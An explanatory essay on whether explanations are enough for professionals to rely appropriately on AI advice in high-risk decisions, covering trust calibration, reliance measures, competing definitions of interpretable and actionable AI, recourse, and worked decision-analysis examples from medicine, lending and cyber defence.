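# Is explainability enough for people to trust AI advice in high-risk decisions?

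## What does it mean to trust an AI recommendation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise doctors, police officers, military staff and other professionals on decisions where a mistake can do serious harm. Usually the system makes a recommendation or prediction and a person makes the final decision, which researchers call decision support. Many of these systems work in ways their users cannot follow. A common proposal is that systems should include explanations with their advice, so that professionals can tell good advice from bad.

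A cardiologist might conclude from an ultrasound recording of a patient's heart under stress that the coronary arteries are diseased, while an AI system analysing the same recording finds no disease. The cardiologist must then decide whether to order further tests or send the patient home. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* compares one such system, EchoGo Pro, with cardiologists' diagnoses of 854 people, and reports what 61 British consultants said they do when the two conflict.

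Physicians interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* wanted to understand the AI's reasoning when it disagreed with their own assessment, just as a cardiologist would ask a colleague who disagreed for their reasons. One said that if the AI gave a completely different diagnosis without an explanation, "of course I would be skeptical at first".

Scepticism is reasonable, but the disagreement alone does not show who is wrong. In a Singapore study of mammograms, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, consultants differed from the AI on 319 readings; the AI was right in 174 and the consultant in 145. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which concerned children with brittle bones, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times and were right 76 times.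 Always deferring to the AI in these disagreements would have been right slightly more than half the time in the Singapore study, but rarely in the fracture study.

### Opaque systems and the kinds of explanation

An opaque system, or black box, is one in which people cannot follow how the input leads to the output. The usual example is a large neural network. It computes its output from a great many numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to anything a cardiologist would recognise as a finding. An explanation is information for a person about why a system produced an output. Explanations of opaque systems are mostly post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the output.

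Five kinds of explanation are common. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, such as one wall of the heart. A factor ranking orders inputs, such as age and blood pressure, by how far each pushed the output up or down. A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would have flipped the result, such as a lower blood pressure that would have changed "diseased" to "healthy". An explanation by similar past cases shows the new scan beside earlier ones with known diagnoses. A written explanation gives reasons for the output in ordinary sentences.

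A post hoc explanation is produced separately from the recommendation, so it can fail independently. Researchers call how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output its faithfulness. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, note that a correct prediction can come with an incorrect explanation, and the reverse. The cardiologist who receives a heat map therefore has to judge the heat map as well as the recommendation. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* doubts that post hoc tools can always settle a conflict between physician and machine, and leaves the clinician responsible for the outcome either way.

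### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most work on trust in AI goes back to a definition from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. By this definition, a cardiologist who is already sure of the diagnosis and glances at the AI's output out of curiosity is not trusting the AI, because they lose nothing if it is wrong.

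Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call a system trustworthy when it is capable of keeping to a "contract", which they insist must be stated explicitly. A system may be trustworthy for ruling out disease in patients like those in its training data but not in patients unlike them. Users can also trust a system for reasons unrelated to its trustworthiness, such as its polished screens, to use one of the paper's examples. Good screens often accompany good predictions because a well-funded project can afford both, but the screens do not make the predictions right. Jacovi and Miller propose testing whether trust is warranted by secretly making the system worse and seeing whether trust falls. If it doesn't, the trust was unwarranted, even if the original system was good.

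Reliance is what a person does with advice, and it can differ from trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the adviser's recommendation anyway, as the best option available. Someone who trusts an adviser in general may also reject a particular piece of advice. Trust questionnaires are therefore a weak guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated willingness to rely on an AI accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

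Schemmer and colleagues observe that much early research tried to raise trust or acceptance. That aim would make sense if the advice were always right, and it makes sense for a seller, whose interests may differ from the user's. Lee and See collected cases in which trusting automation led to accidents. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. These are cases of overreliance, which means following wrong advice. Many such cases stem from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped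 them.

More trust would have helped at the paper mills but made things worse on the ship. Lee and See recommend calibration, which means matching a person's trust to what the system can do. Jacovi and Miller conclude that a good explanation should therefore increase distrust in a system that does not deserve trust. An explanation that raises trust whether the system is sound or faulty has the same effect as the polished screens.

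Even a cardiologist whose trust is well calibrated, who knows that a system is right 85% of the time and trusts it to exactly that degree, can't tell from that figure whether its recommendation is wrong for a particular patient. This is why researchers are also interested in appropriate reliance, which, by the common definition given in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), means agreeing with the AI when its recommendation is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect. Cardiologists interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* said they would rely on the system if it confirmed their own view. That rule is easier to follow, but it prevents the advice from ever correcting a mistake.

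### The DARPA programme

The hope that explanations would lead to appropriate trust owes much to the explainable AI programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA launched the programme in May 2017, and it ended in 2021 according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page states the aim as enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. The programme therefore sought appropriate trust rather than more trust.

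*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the programme's typical user as someone who depends on a system's recommendations, such as an intelligence analyst whose software picks out suspicious activity from masses of data. Many of the alerts are false, and the analyst must decide which to report and which to pursue. The programme's reasoning was that an explanation would give the analyst a mental model of the system, a working idea of where it is strong and where it fails. The analyst could then predict when an alert is likely to be false, and so know when to follow the system and when to doubt it.

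Each step can fail because the analyst may misread the explanation, form a neat but wrong mental model, or have no time to use it. Gunning and Aha were aware of this, and the programme planned to measure user satisfaction, the accuracy of the mental model, task performance and appropriate trust separately. Eleven teams built explainable systems while a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. One project, by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, explained an AI's assessment of a possible collapsed lung by showing radiologists X-rays of similar cases.

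By 2021, about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation that year by programme manager Turek. The first lesson he listed was that users prefer systems that explain their decisions. This finding concerns satisfaction, the first item in the evaluation plan, and users can be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them.

### Measuring reliance

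Appropriate reliance shows itself in behaviour, and Schemmer and colleagues worked out how to count it. The person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. The first answer is essential. Without it, a doctor who ends up agreeing with correct advice might have changed their mind because of the advice or might have thought so all along. For the same reason the method sets aside every case in which the first answer and the advice already match. Two measures remain:

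- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects when the AI is right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that the person keeps when the AI is wrong.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both range from 0 to 1. A low RAIR indicates that people rely too little on the AI, and a low RSR indicates that they rely on it too much. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach 1 on both, because some of an AI's errors are random and have no pattern that a person could detect.

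Suppose a person cannot tell good advice from bad and accepts the AI's answer in 70% of disagreements, regardless of who is right. Their RAIR is then 0.7 and their RSR is 0.3, and the two add up to 1 for any other fixed percentage too. Only a sum above 1 indicates that the person is telling right advice from wrong.

An invented example shows how the measures bear on accuracy. The task is a yes/no diagnosis. The person alone is right 70% of the time and the AI 85%, their errors are independent, and the person never changes an answer that the AI shares. Both are then right in 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% of cases. Only the AI is right in 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5%, and only the person in 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5%. In the last 4.5% both are wrong, and since there are only two possible answers they agree on the wrong one, so nothing prompts a correction. The person's accuracy with the AI's help is therefore:

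Assisted accuracy = 0.595 + 0.255 × RAIR + 0.105 × RSR

Let both measures stand at 0.6. Assisted accuracy is 81.1%, better than the person alone and worse than the AI alone. Now the designers add a persuasive display, which moves RAIR up to 0.9 and RSR down to 0.3. Accuracy rises to 85.6%. In 2,000 cases the change looks like this:

| Who is right at first | Cases | Right in the end, RAIR 0.6 and RSR 0.6 | Right in the end, RAIR 0.9 and RSR 0.3 |
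|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,190 | 1,190 | 1,190 |
| Only the AI | 510 | 306 | 459 |
| Only the person | 210 | 126 | 63 |
| Neither | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,622 | 1,712 |

The person now gives up 70% of the correct answers that the AI contradicts, up from 40%. RAIR and RSR still add up to 1.2, so by that rough measure the person has become no better at spotting bad advice. They switch to the AI's answer more often, and their accuracy improves because the AI is right in 71% of the disagreements.

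Unlike in the example, errors in real cases are seldom independent, because hard scans tend to be hard for everyone, and people sometimes abandon an answer that the AI supports. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians changed 46 correct first diagnoses to wrong ones, including 33 that had matched the AI's. The trade-off in the example does occur. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR. It is uncertain how far such results apply to cardiologists. Raees and Papangelis found RAIR in 10 of their 22 experiments, but 20 of the 22 tested lay people.

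Whether the persuasive display is an improvement depends on the standard. Schemmer and colleagues depart from the case-by-case definition and call reliance appropriate when person and AI together outperform each of them alone. The persuasive display meets this standard, with a combined score of 85.6% against 85% for the AI alone, but the more even-handed reliance falls short at 81.1%. Schemmer and colleagues add that one could also judge appropriateness on ethical grounds, since people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty of oversight.

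Accuracy also counts all errors equally, though in medicine they are rarely equally serious. Schemmer and colleagues describe a physician who would have found a cancer alone but misses it because of wrong advice. In the example, the display leads to 153 extra corrections and the loss of 63 answers that the person already had right, about 2.4 gained for each one lost. If the corrections mostly spare healthy patients a further test and the lost answers are mostly missed cancers, patients are worse off with the display.

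## How do explainable, interpretable and actionable differ?

Proposals for helping people tell right advice from wrong usually call for AI that is explainable, interpretable or actionable, but none of these words has a settled meaning. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" interchangeably. A hospital that orders an "interpretable" system might receive a scoring rule that fits on a card or a neural network with sliders for changing its inputs, and either supplier could cite a published definition.

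### Explainable and interpretable

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it covered several different ideas. Some writers meant transparency: people can understand how the model works. Others meant that the model comes with post hoc explanations. Lipton divided transparency into three levels:

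- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and step has a meaning that a person can put into words, such as a branch of a decision tree for patients whose diastolic blood pressure is above 150.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training method well enough to prove things about it, for example that it will always arrive at the same solution.

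A model can reach one level of transparency and miss another. A formula that adds up 5,000 weighted inputs is decomposable if each input means something, but no doctor could work through it at the bedside. Lipton denied that linear formulas, rule lists and decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a very deep tree may be less transparent than a small neural network. Even a decomposable model can mislead. In a formula for flu risk, the weight for flu vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, so someone who reads only that weight might conclude that the vaccine causes flu. Lipton adds that people have none of the three kinds of transparency. A cardiologist's reasons for a diagnosis are also a post hoc explanation. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's levels and calls interpretability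 "an ill-defined concept".

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as a system's ability to explain or show things "in understandable terms to a human". This definition merges "interpretable" and "explainable", because both a short scoring rule and an opaque network with a good heat map meet it. Since the definition depends on what a human understands, Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to test interpretability on people, ideally experts doing their real work. The easier options were to test lay people on a simplified task or to use a stand-in measure, such as the number of rules in the model, once studies with people had validated it.

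They also thought that many systems don't need to be interpretable. Their example is aircraft collision avoidance, because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the systems in use. Interpretability is needed when nobody can write down everything a system ought to do. For instance, a clinical system might be designed only to lower cholesterol and not account for whether patients will keep taking the drug.

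Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, again distinguishes the two terms. She calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the subject. They might require the predicted risk to rise whenever a certain input rises, or allow only a few inputs because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Rudin accepts that no single definition will fit every field, and describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly restricted ones. One of her example models uses three rules about age and the number of past crimes to predict whether a person will be arrested again.

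Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model built to imitate a black box. A model counts as a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if it is secret, so a simple formula that a company refuses to publish is one too. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explained black boxes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws the distinction differently. Its *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its purpose. Explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, while interpretability concerns why it did and what the decision means to the user.

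*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) illustrates the difference between explanation and interpretation with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. In a medical example, a system advises against antibiotics for a patient with a sore throat. The explanation lists the weights in the system's formula and shows how multiplying them by the patient's symptoms gives a 5–10% probability that the illness is bacterial. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could cause side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance.

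A doctor who asked a colleague to explain the advice would probably hope for the second answer, which is an interpretation in NIST's terms. The formula is also hard to classify. Rudin would probably call it interpretable because it has only about ten inputs, but Broniatowski gives its weights as a typical explanation, suited to technical staff and confusing for many others. NIST has also changed its usage. In its four principles for explainable AI, NIST (2021) required "explainable" systems to give explanations that individual users can understand. Its later framework puts meaning for the user under interpretability instead.

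*Cybertrust* (Kott, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2020), a paper by US Army and university researchers, uses all three terms. It defines explainability as how far people can put an algorithm's internal mechanics into human terms. A system is interpretable if users can change its inputs and see how the recommendation changes, even if they don't understand the algorithm. For example, if software recommends which car to buy, a user can raise the income figure, or increase the family size from three to four, and see what happens to the recommendation. If income affects it a great deal and the fourth family member hardly at all, the user can compare that with their own view of what should matter.

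NIST and Kott et al. both connect interpretability with meaning in context. NIST suggests telling users why the system made a particular recommendation, while Kott et al. would give users controls to experiment with.

Kott and colleagues' definition of "interpretable" differs much more from Rudin's. Rudin calls a model interpretable if people can follow it, which excludes opaque networks by definition. Kott and colleagues allow a network to be completely opaque, provided that users can test it. The two senses need separate names, "interpretable by design" for Rudin's and "interpretable by testing" for Kott and colleagues'.

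A single system can have more than one of these properties. Anyone who can follow three rules about age and past crimes can also work out what the rules would give for an older person, so a model that is interpretable by design is nearly always open to testing. However, being able to test a model doesn't make it interpretable. After a hundred trials on a neural network, its result for the next combination of inputs may still surprise the person testing it.

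### Three meanings of "actionable"

For Kott and colleagues, the person who acts is the decision-maker, and actionable AI gives that person a recommendation, a level of confidence, and enough information to judge whether the advice suits the situation and how well it would hold up if circumstances changed. It should also use the criteria that the person would apply without AI. They turn to multi-criteria decision analysis to find those criteria. In its basic form, this method scores each option on several criteria, multiplies each score by a weight for how much the criterion matters, and adds up the results. For a painkiller dose, the criteria might be pain relief, side effects and cost.

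Work on explainable AI assumes that users will do something with an explanation. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) call an explanation actionable if it supports practical action. To find out which actions, they interviewed nine doctors, ranging from first-year residents to clinicians with more than 30 years' experience, and five computer science teachers.

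The doctors imagined that they were responsible for a patient in a large hospital and were using an AI system to decide drug doses, while other doctors also treated the patient. The teachers imagined using a similar system to place students in courses of different levels. Everyone saw a mock screen whose buttons did nothing, and described aloud what they would want from it and what they would do next. The interviews lasted 72 minutes on average. From the transcripts Mansi and colleagues drew up a catalogue of 12 kinds of information under four themes:

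| Theme | Kinds of information that the professionals wanted |
|---|---|
| Model exposure | How the patient's or student's data connect to the output; what other inputs would have produced |
| Model creation | Technical details, including accuracy; the creators' assumptions about use; where the data came from |
| User environment | Cross-references to trusted outside sources; the qualifications of creators and other users; other users' experiences; relationships with other users |
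| User accountability | Ways to get help or report a problem; consequences for the user; consequences for others, such as patients |

The catalogue links this information to 60 actions. Thirteen are interactions with the AI system, such as correcting a patient's data. Seventeen take place outside it, such as consulting a colleague. The other 30 are mental, such as comparing the advice with what one already knows.

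Much of the information the professionals wanted had little to do with how the model works, so a heat map or factor ranking would not provide it. One doctor said that a pain specialist's rejection of the AI's suggestion would carry different weight from a third-year resident's. Another wanted to see drug costs next to the advice, to judge whether the patient could afford the treatment.

Participants asked for cross-references to outside sources, such as practice guidelines and research papers, more often than any other kind of information. Designers may have neglected them. In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, Mansi and Riedl (2023) compiled an earlier catalogue from published research and found knowledge from outside the model in at most two papers. However, the mock screen may have encouraged the request because it included a search bar for such sources, which many participants used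 heavily.

Mental actions account for about 2,190 of the 2,660 actions that the researchers counted, or 82%. It is debatable whether they should count as actions. One doctor said that information about the model's variables would make them trust the application more, but conceded that this was "not an active verb". Mansi and Riedl argue that mental actions should count because what people believe affects what they do. For example, a doctor's decision to stop relying on a system is a mental action, but it may change how they treat the next patient.

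The broad sense of "actionable" is so easy to meet that it includes explanations that can make reliance worse. If gaining trust counts as an action, then an explanation that produces undeserved trust is actionable, and so are the polished screens that Jacovi and Miller warned about.

The study is also small. The researchers recruited fourteen people through online messages, their own contacts and then the participants' contacts, and asked what they would do in an imagined situation. They might act differently with a real patient and ten minutes to spare. The screens contained mostly text, so the catalogue may not suit fields such as radiology, where explanations are often images. Mansi and colleagues call their findings formative, and expect developers to use the catalogue to state which actions an explanation should lead to and then check whether users take them.

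In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) apply the word "actionable" to research findings. By "interpretability" they mean the research field that tries to explain how neural networks work, which mostly studies models that Rudin would not call interpretable. They call this research actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions with a purpose beyond interpretability research. An action here is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. This test is stricter than Mansi's, because a doctor who reads an explanation and then does what they already planned to do has not acted on it.

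Actionability in this sense varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions for changing a model. Validation is how well someone has shown that the action works.

Research can start low on both concreteness and validation and still prove useful. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that certain layers of a language model work like a store of keys and values. They recommended no particular action, but other researchers, including Meng and colleagues, later used the idea to build and test methods for editing a model without retraining it. Orgad and colleagues rate these methods high on both dimensions. By the same measures, Mansi's catalogue of 60 actions is fairly concrete but has little validation, since nobody in the study received the information and acted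 on it.

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to specify who is supposed to act on their findings. A developer may need to know which component of a network causes an error, whereas a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features. They also ask whether methods that change a model work better than simpler ones, such as rewording its instructions. The most direct test of explanations meant for users is whether they help people do their own task better.

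In all three senses, "actionable" means that a person gets what they need to choose and carry out a next step. For Kott that person is the decision-maker, for Mansi the user of the system, and for Orgad often the developer, who may never meet a patient or a borrower.

### Recourse

Unlike these people, a borrower who is refused a loan is affected by the decision and wants to know what would change it. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model by changing things about themselves that they can change. People can usually change their income and debt, but they can't change their age.

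Their tool finds the easiest such change, and works for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Let *x* be the applicant's data, *f* the model, with +1 for approval, and *A(x)* the set of changes that this applicant could make. The tool looks for the change *a* that solves:

minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* in *A(x)*

The solution, if one exists, is the applicant's easiest route to approval. If there is none, this proves that the applicant has no recourse. In an example from Ustun and colleagues, an applicant could get the loan by reducing their credit cards from five to three, cutting a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account.

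Recourse differs from explanation because the easiest change that would reverse a refusal may not involve the main reason for it. A model that is interpretable by design may also offer no recourse. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives an invented example with two inputs, age and savings. Among applicants aged 60 or over, 10 of the 40 with savings of at least 60,000 repaid their loans, as did 10 of the 30 with less. Most applicants in both groups did not repay, so the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over. This model is easy to understand, but a 62-year-old cannot get a loan from it by saving more.

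Explanations that lenders already send can fail borrowers in a similar way. US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and many comply by listing the top factors from a factor ranking. Cheon and colleagues call the result "reasons without recourse". They trained a model on credit data and examined one applicant it rejected. SHAP, a common ranking method, ranked four factors highest, but changing any one of them would not have secured the loan. Changing either of two other factors, monthly income or having several credit lines, would have.

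Cheon and colleagues propose ranking factors by a responsiveness score, the share of possible changes to a factor that would lead to approval. In another of their invented examples, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. The model would approve the application if the applicant had two loans or none, but not one, so the score for loans is 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that factor scores 1, and age scores 0.

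Even real recourse guarantees only a change in the model's output. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending exactly as before. They then get the loan without being any more able to repay it, so the bank's prediction is less accurate.

### The properties in one loan decision

Suppose software advises a loan officer to refuse a 62-year-old applicant. Each row of the table describes a different version of the software that has one of the properties but lacks some of the others. The versions are invented, though the two-input model follows Cheon's example.

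| Property | What this version provides | What it can still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable | A ranking with age and credit use as the top reasons for the refusal | A model that the officer can follow, and any change that would help the applicant |
| Interpretable by design | A rule that fits on a card: approve applicants under 60 who have savings of at least 60,000 | Recourse, because a 62-year-old can never qualify |
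| Interpretable in context | A statement that the bank would probably lose money on this loan | Any account of how the model reached that result |
| Interpretable by testing | Sliders for income and debt that show when the advice changes | A model that the officer can follow, and a level of confidence |
| Actionable for the decision-maker | Advice to refuse, with 80% confidence and the likely profit and loss under the bank's own criteria | Any way to follow the model or test it |
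| Actionable as an explanation | A note that the applicant's pension record is missing, and the name of a colleague who can find it | A view of how the model weighs a pension against other income |
| Actionable as a research finding | Evidence that the model treats missing pension records as zero income, and a tested correction for its developers | Anything that the officer can use for today's application |
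| Recourse | A promise of approval if the applicant cuts their debt to $1,000 | The main reasons for the refusal |

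## Why ask for actionable and interpretable AI instead of explanations?

Explainability gets the most attention of all these properties, and Kott and colleagues think this is a mistake. *Cybertrust*, their six-page article in *IEEE Computer*, argues that high-stakes AI should instead be actionable and interpretable by testing. The article reports no experiment, so the case for the proposal depends on its reasoning.

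### The case against relying on explanations

A person and an AI system will sometimes reach different conclusions about the same case. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the person should usually follow it, but people are reluctant to do that without a reason. Explanations are supposed to supply one. Kott and colleagues accept that some understanding of how a system operates helps users predict what it will do, but they think trust comes from many interactions in which the system behaves predictably and well.

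They also doubt that explanations are always possible, because some computations are too complex to put into human terms. A neural network that detects intrusions might combine thousands of small irregularities in network traffic, none of them suspicious alone. An explanation short enough to follow would leave out most of that computation.

Even a correct and readable explanation may not help someone make a decision. Suppose software detects a possible intrusion in an application that troops are using during an operation, and an officer must decide whether to shut the application down. The explanation lists an odd login time and a burst of outgoing data as the reasons for the alarm. The officer still doesn't know how badly a shutdown would hurt the operation, or whether a milder measure would stop the intruder.

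Finally, Kott and colleagues warn that forcing AI to explain itself could limit it to capabilities "reconcilable with human cognition". If developers may only use systems whose reasoning people can follow, they must give up systems that find patterns people cannot grasp, and finding such patterns is one of the reasons for using AI. This is a serious objection to requiring models that are interpretable by design. It applies much less to post hoc explanations, such as heat maps or factor rankings, because they don't change the model. The concern with those is whether they accurately reflect the model's reasoning.

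Another reason to prefer tests comes from statistics. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, distinguish between asking what a change to an input would do and asking which input was responsible for the output. Anyone who can run the model can answer the first question by changing the input. The second is harder, because changing any one of several inputs might have reversed the result. Mase and colleagues compare this to an election that a candidate lost by 10,000 votes. An issue that lost her 11,000 votes looks like the reason for her defeat, unless ten issues each lost her that many. Methods of ranking factors define responsibility differently, and comparing the methods cannot settle which definition is right.

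### Should a person who disagrees follow the AI?

For yes/no questions, a little arithmetic is enough to test the premise that people should usually follow a more accurate AI. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the person's accuracy, and *b* the share of cases in which both are right. The AI alone is right in *a* − *b* of cases and the person alone in *h* − *b*, so:

P(only AI right) − P(only person right) = (*a* − *b*) − (*h* − *b*) = *a* − *h*

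Because *b* cancels out, this holds no matter how much the errors overlap. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, so an AI that is more accurate than the person is right in more than half of their disagreements. In the earlier example, where the person is 70% accurate, the AI is 85% accurate and their errors are independent, the difference is 15 percentage points and the AI is right in 71% of the disagreements.

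That percentage does depend on the overlap. If *d* is the share of cases in which they disagree, then:

P(AI right, given a disagreement) = 1/2 + (*a* − *h*) / 2*d*

If the person and the AI never made a mistake on the same case, they would disagree in 45% of cases, and the AI would be right in 67% of those. If the AI made mistakes only on cases the person also got wrong, they would disagree in 15% of cases, and the AI would be right every time. So at these accuracies the AI is right in at least two thirds of disagreements, and the argument for following it gets stronger as more of their mistakes overlap.

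The premise fails when the person knows more than the AI. If the person is right 95% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, then only the AI is right in 4.25% of cases and only the person is right in 14.25%. The AI is therefore right in only 23% of disagreements. The radiologists who read X-rays of children with brittle bones were in this position.

An officer might be less accurate than the software overall but far more accurate on cases where they have information it lacks. For example, if they know that engineers have scheduled a large data transfer for tonight, they have good reason to dismiss an alarm about outgoing data, however good the software's record is.

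The premise also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose an officer suspects an intrusion, the software finds none, and the software is right in 71% of such disagreements. The officer should still act if missing an attack is more than about 2.4 times as bad as reacting to a false alarm.

When there are more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. The subtraction still works, so the AI's answer is still more likely to be right than the person's.

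### Tests, confidence and decision analysis

The premise therefore gives users a sensible default, but they need a way to tell when to depart from it. Kott and colleagues first propose letting users change the inputs, as in the car-buying example. They also want the system to report confidence, but the paper is inconsistent about whose. The abstract refers to the user's confidence in the recommendations, and the main text refers to the system's. These can differ, since polished screens can raise users' confidence without raising the system's.

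The rest of the remedy is multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores options on several criteria and weights the scores. Linkov, who co-wrote *Cybertrust*, had already worked on it in environmental management. *Multicriteria Decision Analysis* (Linkov, Satterstrom and colleagues, 2006) applied it to contaminated sediments, which can involve several regulators, stakeholder groups and kinds of toxic risk at once. In *Cybertrust*, the AI would supply this kind of analysis with its advice and repeat it for different possible futures to see whether the advice still holds.

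One of the paper's cases is a cyberattack. In the following version, the options and numbers are invented. The software has detected a probable intrusion in an application that an operation depends on, and the officer can disable the application, isolate it from the rest of the network, or leave it running and monitor it. Two criteria matter: containing the attack and continuing the mission. Containment has weight *w* and continuity has the remaining weight, 1 − *w*:

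Value = *w* × containment + (1 − *w*) × continuity

| Option | Containment | Mission continuity | Value if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Isolate | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Monitor | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

At equal weights, the software recommends isolating the application. The officer can check how firm this advice is by finding the weights at which it changes. The value of isolating is 0.6 + 0.1*w*, that of monitoring is 0.9 − 0.6*w*, and that of disabling is 0.2 + 0.7*w*. Isolating beats monitoring when *w* is above about 0.43, and beats disabling when *w* is below about 0.67. So isolating is best when containment matters between 0.75 and 2 times as much as continuity.

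The officer only needs to judge whether the weight falls in that range, not its exact value. If the application is guiding an evacuation for the next hour, continuity may matter far more than containment, which gives the officer a reason to monitor even if they trust the software. A factor ranking would show that the login time and the outgoing data triggered the alarm, but not how close the decision was or which of the officer's priorities could change it.

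The switching points also help locate a disagreement. Suppose the officer's instinct is to disable the application. If they think containment matters three times as much as continuity, then *w* is 0.75 and the software's scores also favor disabling it. If they think the two matter equally, they must disagree with at least one of the scores, and can ask where that score came from.

In a second possible future, the malware can get past the isolation. The containment score for isolating then falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and the other scores stay the same. Isolating is now never the best option, because monitoring is best if *w* is below about 0.54 and disabling is best above that. The officer does not know which future is coming, but can work out how likely the bad one would have to be to change the decision. If its probability is *p* and the weights are equal, isolating is worth 0.65 − 0.15*p* on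 average and monitoring is worth 0.60, so isolating is better as long as *p* is below one third. A specialist may be able to say whether the chance of escape is above or below one third without knowing how the software works.

### What input tests can miss

Users who test a system will naturally change one input at a time, which can mislead them. For example, the software might recommend disabling an application only after both a foreign login and a large data transfer. If neither has happened, adding just one doesn't change the advice, and the officer may conclude that neither matters. But when both have happened, removing either one changes the advice, so each looks decisive.

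Modellers have the same problem. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) picture a model's possible inputs as a cube with the usual case at the centre. Changing one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never the corners, where several inputs are extreme together. All the tested points lie within the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With three inputs, the ball fills about half of the cube, but with ten it fills only a quarter of one percent, leaving the rest unexplored. They call such testing perfunctory unless the model is known to be linear.

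Saltelli and colleagues also explain why modellers keep changing one input at a time. When only one input has changed, the cause of any change in the output is obvious. Changing several inputs together is harder to interpret and more likely to make a model go wrong, though they count this as an advantage because it nearly always uncovers errors.

Combinations matter in current AI systems too. Most audits of bias in language models examine one identity at a time, according to *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 13 open models answer questionnaire items about 10,000 invented Indian personas. In 12 of the models, the combined effect of caste and class differed from the sum of their separate effects. To test ways of detecting such effects, the researchers also planted some of known size in artificial data. A common rule, which flags combinations that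 stand out more than each of their parts, found only 32% of the planted effects, even after the researchers repaired its statistical test. Their own method, which compares each combination with the sum of its parts, found 84%.

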